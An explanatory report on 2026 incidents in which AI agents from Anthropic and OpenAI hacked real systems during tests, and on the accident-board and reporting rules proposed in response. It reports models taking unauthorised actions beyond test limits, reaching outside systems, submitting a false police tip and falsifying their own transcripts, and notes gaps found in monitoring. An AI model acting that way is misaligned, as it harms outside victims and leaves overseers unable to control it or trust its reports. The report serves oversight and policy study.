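OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to examine its own tests. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. An outside organisation had built the test environment and mistakenly left it connected to the internet, so the models did not have to break out of a sandbox. On 4 August the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which the testers had deliberately provided internet access.

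In a preliminary explanation published on 31 August, Anthropic identified two faults in the models. The first was motivated reasoning. Testers had told the models that their surroundings were simulated, and when evidence to the contrary appeared, the models may have interpreted it to fit that belief. The second was recklessness, a willingness to cause harm on the real internet to solve a narrow task. The design of the tests also contributed, because testers had wrongly told the models that they had no internet access, and one fictional target had the same name as a real website.

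The company had not yet established how far the models had recognised that the systems were real. If the models had been misled, accurate instructions and a properly sealed environment might prevent most repeats. If they had recognised this and carried on, the fault would remain in the model when it was used elsewhere, and a better sandbox would only limit the damage.

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and, more briefly, its internal hacking tests. It also suspended its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Before restarting the internal tests, it added a program that blocks attempts to probe or leave the sandbox, ends the task and alerts a person. By 31 August most of the reinforcement learning had resumed, but some environments were still suspended pending a manual review or a better version of that program.

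Outside testers had to commit to a set of practices before they could resume:

- Run hacking tests without internet access by default, and check the configuration each time. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the tester will first work out whether they can reliably halt a model that exceeds its limits.
- Have the model try to escape under close supervision before the test begins.
- Confirm that each task is solvable in principle.
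- Give the model its limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", and avoid claims about the environment that may turn out to be false.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout, and end any run that goes beyond its limits.

The supervised escape attempt is a sensible precaution, but a test with no escapes can reassure people too much. If 1,000 attempts produce no escape, the rule of three gives 95% confidence only that the risk is below about 3 in 1,000 per attempt. A risk just under that limit would lead to about 30 escapes in 10,000 tests.

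Anthropic also reviewed records of its recent internal tests. It found no case of a model breaking through its sandbox tools to reach forbidden outside resources, although models had used configuration errors. That spring, the company had already moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, paused most new product features, and set strict conditions for each team's return to normal work. Anthropic said this security effort had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations.

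By the end of November Anthropic had also begun to train and run its most sensitive models only on computing clusters with tightly restricted access, and it was reviewing its RL environments again, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

### A delay that no incident prompted

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text and other data. Anthropic delayed it to improve security and to make the model's behaviour match human intentions more closely. Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted the decision and that the company would extend the delay if it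 was dissatisfied with progress by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

The summer's accidents still helped to shape the policy. In his first essay on the subject, in September, Amodei had cited the Hugging Face intrusion and argued that a more capable system behaving the same way could do far more damage, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported. His other reason was that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors.

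Anthropic also began a trial in which it waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Safety and security work can start at once. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the company is moving more than 100 additional staff to such work and that Amodei presented all these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. He wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

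Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the new one. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its share prospectus, filed on 26 October, so the decision was at least five weeks old when the essay presented it. Tech Trenches concedes that the filing makes the delay more credible, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. It also notes that Anthropic released new versions of its models in September and November. The delay affected a future product, although Anthropic was also holding back some newer models from general release until its filters against misuse improved.

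Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining may postpone dangerous capabilities by much less than that. Mynavi News reported that the company's smaller-scale research continues in the meantime, so pretraining can use six more weeks of ideas when it starts. Rivals also keep working during the delay.

Amodei nevertheless called six weeks "substantial", because American AI developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that delays alone can lose much of its lead while the field barely slows, so Amodei wants the rule to apply to everyone. Until it does, commercial pressure on Anthropic to end the experiment will grow whenever a competitor catches up.

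### What stopped and what continued

By 19 August every major AI developer had reported cyber incidents, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which would include Google. Meta disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing. The frontier companies signed a joint letter on "pacing", but it did not commit any of them to a particular pause. The table covers OpenAI and Anthropic, which described their changes in the most detail.

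| Developer and practice | Outcome | Dates (2026) | Stated condition for return |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: running code and using internet tools in research clusters | Suspended, then resumed case by case | From July | Each piece of work meets the new security rules |
| OpenAI: RL on models intended for release | Suspended, then modified | Two weeks, announced 18 August | Stronger research environments and wider monitoring |
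| OpenAI: largest planned RL run | Suspended | Still on hold on 26 August | Evidence from smaller runs that the model behaves as intended |
| OpenAI: work on Astra below the new security standard | Suspended | From 7 August | Move to environments that meet the standard |
| OpenAI: training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | Suspended, then resumed | Until 1 October, after the breach of 20 September | Gap closed and further attacks on its own system |
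| OpenAI: training the model involved in the September breach | Withdrawn | September | None |
| OpenAI: live internet access in frontier training | Replaced by offline copies of the web | Policy published 18 November | None |
| Anthropic: Mythos Preview training run | Three days discarded, run modified | February | Changed environments |
| Anthropic: changes to RL environments | Suspended, then resumed | About a month from April | New certification for each repaired environment |
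| Anthropic: hacking tests of unreleased models | Suspended, then modified | Resumed by 31 August | Blocking program inside the company, agreed practices outside it |
| Anthropic: higher-risk RL environments | Suspended, most then resumed | Several weeks from about August | Manual review or an improved monitor |
| Anthropic: internet access during hacking tests | Modified, off by default | By 31 August | Case by case, if testers can reliably halt a model that exceeds its limits |
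| Anthropic: pretraining of the next model | Suspended before it began | November to at least January 2027 | Satisfactory progress on security and behaviour |
| Both: hacking tests with reduced safeguards | Modified | Continuing | Not applicable |

Training one faulty model and using live internet access in frontier training were the only practices in the table that either company ended without planning to resume. Live internet access was much easier to give up because it had a substitute. The other entries were either conditional stops or changes in how the company did the work. Neither company proposed abandoning reinforcement learning, although both identified flaws in it as a cause of the incidents.

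The argument for continuing to test with reduced safeguards is strong, and Astra is the best example. OpenAI's tests gave it reason to treat the model as potentially Critical during development, and the company then stopped any work on it that did not meet the stricter rules. Without those tests, training might have continued under weaker controls. But outsiders bear part of the risk. Hugging Face gained nothing from OpenAI's test and had not agreed to take part, like the guests in the New Orleans motel that the training flight hit in 1967.

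For most hacking tests, a developer can reduce that risk by cutting off internet access. This doesn't weaken the measurement, because an agent attacking a target inside the sandbox does not need the internet. Tests of how a model would attack real, defended networks are harder to replace, because a copy of a network leaves out the people who defend it. A developer that gives up live access will be somewhat less certain how well its model can attack such networks, which is the ability it most needs to measure.

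The 198 ExploitGym tasks that no model has solved pose a similar choice. Removing them all would make the test safer, but it would also remove the difficult, solvable ones, which are the most likely to reveal that a new model has suddenly become more capable and dangerous. An unsolvable task measures nothing and rewards only agents that look for a way outside the test. Testers could separate the two kinds by confirming that each task is solvable, as Anthropic requires, though this would take some expert time before the test begins.

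## Outside checks on promised changes

Most of what the public knows about the changes at OpenAI and Anthropic comes from the two companies. In aviation and the chemical industry, official boards make recommendations after an accident and publicly report whether each organisation followed them. British public inquiries usually close before anyone can judge this. The outsiders who examined AI developers in 2026 came by invitation, and they mostly studied what had gone wrong, not whether the repairs worked.

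### How accident boards follow up

The NTSB addresses each recommendation to a named organisation, such as the FAA, and keeps a public record of the reply. The Transportation Department, which includes the FAA, has 90 days to answer. The board then gives the recommendation a status. "Open, acceptable response" means the recipient is making progress, and "closed, acceptable action" means it has finished. "Closed, unacceptable action" means the recipient has not done what the board wanted and the board no longer expects it to. The Chemical Safety Board uses similar labels, and its members vote on them, as they did on OSHA's response about gas blows.

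The NTSB has long reported that recipients act acceptably on more than 80% of its recommendations, and the Chemical Safety Board has closed more than 80% of its own. These figures measure different things, because a board can close a recommendation that the recipient refused. If recipients carry out 75 of 100 recommendations, refuse 15 and are still working on 10, the closure rate is 90%, but only 75% of the changes have been made. Both boards also rely heavily on documents from the recipient, so they can fail to notice that a documented change was never made.

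A high acceptance rate can hide an organisation's refusal of an important safety recommendation. Since 2008 the NTSB has recommended equipment called ADS-B In, which shows pilots the positions of nearby aircraft. On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people, and the board concluded that the equipment would have prevented the accident. Shepardson (2026) reported for Reuters, in *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation*, that the board also found the FAA had failed to act on recommendations to move helicopters away from the airport.

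A Senate bill to require the equipment failed in the House by one vote in February 2026. House leaders offered their own bill, which they said addressed the NTSB's 50 recommendations. WTOP News' *NTSB chair slams House aviation bill as ‘watered-down’ after 67 deaths* (2026) reports that the NTSB then published a side-by-side comparison showing where the House bill fell short. The board could contest the House leaders' claim because it had a written list and still existed to defend it, but it could not make them act. Its chair, Jennifer Homendy, told senators that Congress could make the recommendations binding by passing a law that refers to the board's report, according to Roll Call's *NTSB chair says Senate bill could have prevented DC air crash* (2026). The House passed a bill in April, but the two chambers were still negotiating in July, 18 years after the board first recommended the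 equipment.

### British inquiries that nobody follows up

A British public inquiry disbands once it has reported, so it has no role in checking what happens next. The Institute for Government counted 68 inquiries between 1990 and 2017 and found that parliamentary select committees had fully followed up only six of them. In September 2024 a House of Lords committee on statutory inquiries criticised this weak monitoring and proposed a permanent parliamentary committee to take it over.

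In September 2024 the inquiry into the 2017 fire at Grenfell Tower, which killed 72 people in London, asked the government to keep a public record of recommendations by select committees, coroners and public inquiries, and of its response to each. The fire had shown why such a record was needed. After six people died in a fire at Lakanal House, another London tower block, a coroner advised ministers in 2013 to review the official guidance on fire safety in buildings. Ministers had not finished the review when Grenfell burned four years later.

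In 2025 the government agreed to publish a record of inquiries' recommendations. The record will make it easier to see when a department has stopped reporting progress, but somebody still has to check whether the department's reports are accurate. The panel on the Brecon Beacons deaths did this when it went back to the units in 2016. Few British inquiries have been followed up this way.

### Who investigated the AI developers

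After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI let two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety groups, investigate on its premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the three spent six days there, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. To read them all on site, each investigator would have had to get through about 70 a day, and many were extremely long, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

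OpenAI could redact any information that was not already public. METR and Redwood could describe the terms of the work, and they stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report noted it. The private version contained more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version.

The investigation revealed that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack, and that about 7% of the transcripts examined contained small falsifications by the agents. But its scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and the company's planned changes, so it could not establish whether OpenAI was fixing the right things.

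A separate review came closer to checking safeguards. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI to test its internal monitoring, with access to code, documents and some technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that both worked under escort on computers that stayed in the building. In October 2026 the testers reported gaps in the monitoring.

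OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. This time the two outside groups had also agreed not to disclose on their own what OpenAI redacted, although they expected more openness in future. OpenAI told them it had since patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, so the repairs would still count as open in the NTSB's terms.

On 9 September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident that its first review had missed and announced an outside investigation by METR. According to Reuters' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, METR would have broad access, including to transcripts from outside the incident period, and employees could share confidential information with it. The agreement ran for eight weeks, and the two sides could extend it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using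 AI to speed up its own development?* points out that METR's 5 November report on Anthropic came from a different project, about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic's redactions limited the detail METR could give in that report too, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

METR depends on invitations from developers. It acknowledged that, while drafting its report and negotiating redactions, it knew a harsh one might discourage developers from letting outsiders in again, and that this had affected its judgement calls. It stood by its substantive conclusions. In October, METR staff member Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous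 OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). An accident board faces less of this pressure because it does not need a company's permission to investigate.

### What developers must report

California's frontier AI law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

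The Hugging Face intrusion injured nobody, and Californian officials said it did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a GovAI policy brief by Zaheed Kara. The law would therefore not have required OpenAI to tell the state about the most serious known escape of the year.

Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, agree to send a first report within two days of learning of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The code is voluntary, but it sets out a way to comply with a binding duty in the EU's AI Act. OpenAI notified the EU about Hugging Face. Kara criticises the European rules for not requiring an independent investigation, and for not requiring developers to share what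 they learn with one another.

On 4 October, the White House set up an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Days later, after Anthropic revealed that a model had submitted 20 visa applications on a live State Department website, the task force told developers that they must disclose such incidents immediately. It called disclosure a national security duty rather than a voluntary step, but its statement, as reported in UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, included no penalty or means of enforcement.

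Three federal agencies then published voluntary guidance for incidents in training and testing. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, writes that the guidance mainly distinguishes cybersecurity incidents, which target a computer system or information, from "control incidents", in which the AI system is the source. In a control incident, an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. Actions directed by an attacker, for example through instructions hidden in a web page, do not count. The guidance does not require harm to outsiders, so it would cover many incidents that California's law leaves out.

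The guidance also defines near misses and gives companies a channel for reporting them. It recommends that developers keep logs that are hard to tamper with, find the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting a system. These steps suit the year's incidents well, particularly because some agents had falsified their own transcripts. But the guidance is voluntary, and no agency has to confirm that a developer strengthened its controls before restarting the system.

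### How long the victims waited

The delays in 2026 varied widely, and the published figures do not all measure the same interval.

| Incident | What the figure measures | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Start of the attack to OpenAI's public admission | 10 days |
| Claude sends police a false tip | Submission to Anthropic's discovery of it | 72 days |
| OpenAI's agents breach an Australian government portal | Time OpenAI took to notify the agency | 84 days |
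| An early Claude model gets into company systems | Incident to public disclosure | About 8 months |

The delay was shortest where the victim had already made the intrusion public. In Australia, agents had reached public and non-public files on a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, which delivers health and social payments. The public learned of the breach from the prime minister, Anthony Albanese. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security* gives the 84-day figure.

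On 18 July, while working through example tasks on random web pages, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a made-up tip about an unsolved homicide to the Philadelphia police. The police system flagged it as spam, and no investigator received it. Anthropic found the submission on 28 September, and the police learned of it in early October. Search Engine Journal reported that the department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

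Almost all of that delay came before Anthropic knew what had happened. In November a panel of experts advising California's governor, Gavin Newsom, recommended cutting the state's reporting window from 15 days to 48 hours. If the law had covered the false tip, Anthropic would have had until 13 October to report it under the current window and until 30 September under the shorter one. The change would have saved at most 13 days, while 72 days passed before discovery. To shorten those 72 days, developers need to monitor their models' actions as they happen. A shorter reporting window is still useful when a developer knows about a breach and hesitates to admit it.

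Fast reporting also achieves little if nobody can act on the report. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* warns that reporting rules without enforcement "document incidents faster without preventing them". It summarises a December 2025 session in London where experts from government, industry and research discussed the problem.

### Whether AI lacks an accident board

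Accident boards already investigate AI that drives cars or flies aircraft. The NTSB investigated Uber's test car in Tempe and the software on the 737 MAX. No comparable body covers AI agents that break into computers or chatbots that harm their users. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models and disclosed one of this year's incidents, but it cannot force developers to cooperate. The European Commission can demand documents and evaluate models under the AI Act, though it uses these powers mainly to enforce the law rather than to explain accidents. Courts can also force companies to hand over evidence. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over its agents' cyberattacks, but a lawsuit is meant to establish liability and may end in a settlement.

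The United States also set up a similar review body for computer security, then abandoned it. In 2021 President Joe Biden ordered the creation of a board to review serious cyber incidents, modelled on the NTSB, as PubKGroup's *Biden Calls for NTSB-Style Investigation of Cybersecurity Incidents* noted. The Cyber Safety Review Board published reports on three subjects, including an intrusion into Microsoft's email service, but it could not subpoena evidence. The Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese hacking of American telephone companies. The administration could end the board without Congress's approval because an executive order had created it.

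A permanent board for AI could investigate companies that do not invite it. OpenAI and Anthropic invited METR to investigate, but models from Google and Meta also got into real systems. A board could compare all four companies' controls, publish without their approval and check again a year later. It could also examine failures that several developers share, such as tests that wrongly tell a model it is offline. A single company has little reason to study such failures across the industry.

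Developers object to outside evaluation mainly because they fear that evaluators could pass proprietary information to rivals. A detailed account of a weakness could also help attackers. The Financial Express opinion article *Question mark over AI giants’ audits* proposes that an independent reviewer with security expertise decide what to withhold, while the evaluator keeps control of its conclusions and records why anything is missing. That would deal with the security risk without letting a company suppress an embarrassing finding.

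Candour is harder to secure, because a frank report on what engineers knew, and when, could also help a plaintiff or prosecutor, as Hoefer points out. American aviation law partly addresses this by barring claimants from using the NTSB's accident reports in lawsuits for damages, although the facts its investigators collect can still be used in court. GovAI's brief recommends trying similar protection for companies that report early. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, on the news page of the software company Emergent, reports that the task force urged agencies in November to limit liability for 12 months, but it relies on an unnamed official. Such protection would harm victims if it covered evidence they need in court, so the narrower aviation rule is the better model.

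Outside investigations can be useful even though AI developers release models quickly. The NTSB took about a year to finish its report on the Washington collision, and an AI developer can release several models in that time. But the board issued urgent recommendations on helicopter routes within six weeks of the crash, and METR published on Hugging Face about six weeks after the attack. A slower report can still be useful because sandboxes, monitoring and reward systems outlast individual models.

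An AI board would have trouble finding experts, because most people who understand frontier training work for AI companies or recently did. The NTSB has a similar difficulty with new aircraft. It lets manufacturers and airlines contribute engineers to an investigation as formal parties, while its own staff write the analysis. This gives it technical knowledge but also makes it somewhat dependent on the companies. An AI board would probably be more dependent at first, and would need rules on how soon its investigators could take jobs at companies they had examined.

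A small board would also need a rule for choosing its cases, because it could investigate only a few. Tom's Hardware, citing Axios, reports that developers and researchers were looking into tens of thousands of incidents in September, many of them failed attempts that harmed nobody.

### The proposals in late 2026

Senator Ed Markey's Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act comes closest to an NTSB for AI. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* describes a five-member board that could issue subpoenas and would have to publish its findings, but would have no regulatory role. The president would appoint the members and the Senate would confirm them, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*. The bill would also create a voluntary, anonymous system for reporting near misses. The bill focuses on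 major cyber incidents, particularly those involving federal systems and critical infrastructure, so it would not cover a chatbot's part in a suicide.

Another bill, a Senate draft from July (U.S. Senate, 2026), would put an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The officials who run the agencies involved would help choose its members. This arrangement would make the board quicker to set up but less independent. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced by Representative Nathaniel Moran, would give developers seven days to report dangerous activity to the Commerce Department, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*.

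The FRONTIER Act, which OpenAI supports, would place outside evaluators inside the companies. It would also let the Commerce Department suspend or restrict a model that it finds to be an "imminent catastrophic risk", CFO Dive reported. That power goes beyond anything the NTSB has. It is relevant to a concern raised by Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, who argues in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) that testers cannot change companies' behaviour by themselves. The NTSB's experience with ADS-B In supports her view, because good advice and a public record did not make the FAA or Congress act for 18 years.

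California may act before Congress. In September it passed laws to set standards for AI auditors and create a public register of them. Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that Newsom's panel also wants compulsory independent testing and a power to order an emergency shutdown. The panel suggested that state officials consider choosing each company's auditor, which would ease the soft pressure that Saurous described. The panel's proposals are recommendations, and legislators do not return to Sacramento until 7 December.

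The federal task force has until early February 2027, 120 days from its creation, to advise the president, and its head, Jay Clayton, has said it is considering compulsory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The companies that signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House in September have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reported on 4 December that an independent committee, which will judge whether the companies are keeping to the accord, is due to meet by 31 January.

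That committee could adopt the easiest part of the NTSB's method without waiting for a law. It could list each change the developers promised after the summer's incidents, publish its status, and mark it closed only after an outsider had tested it. It would still depend on the companies for access, but any refusal would appear on the list.
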